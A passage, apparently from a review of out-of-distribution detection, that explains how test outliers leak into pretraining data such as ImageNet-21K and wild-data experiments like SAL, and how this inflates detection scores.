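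Leakage can also happen before anyone chooses a surrogate. Li and colleagues compared 54 networks, some of which were pretrained on ImageNet-21K before their final training on the usual thousand classes. ImageNet-OOD consists of other images from ImageNet-21K, so the pretrained networks had already learned its classes. They had a much higher AUROC on it than other networks with nearly the same classification accuracy. A detector built on such a network can appear to need no outliers even though the network was trained on labelled outliers during pretraining.

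Experiments with wild data have a similar problem when the wild and test outliers come from the same dataset. SAL's miss rate on CIFAR-10 was ten times as high when they came from different datasets. To measure the effect of leakage on its own, one could remove the test classes and closely related classes from a surrogate, replace them with the same number of unrelated images and retrain. None of these studies made that comparison.
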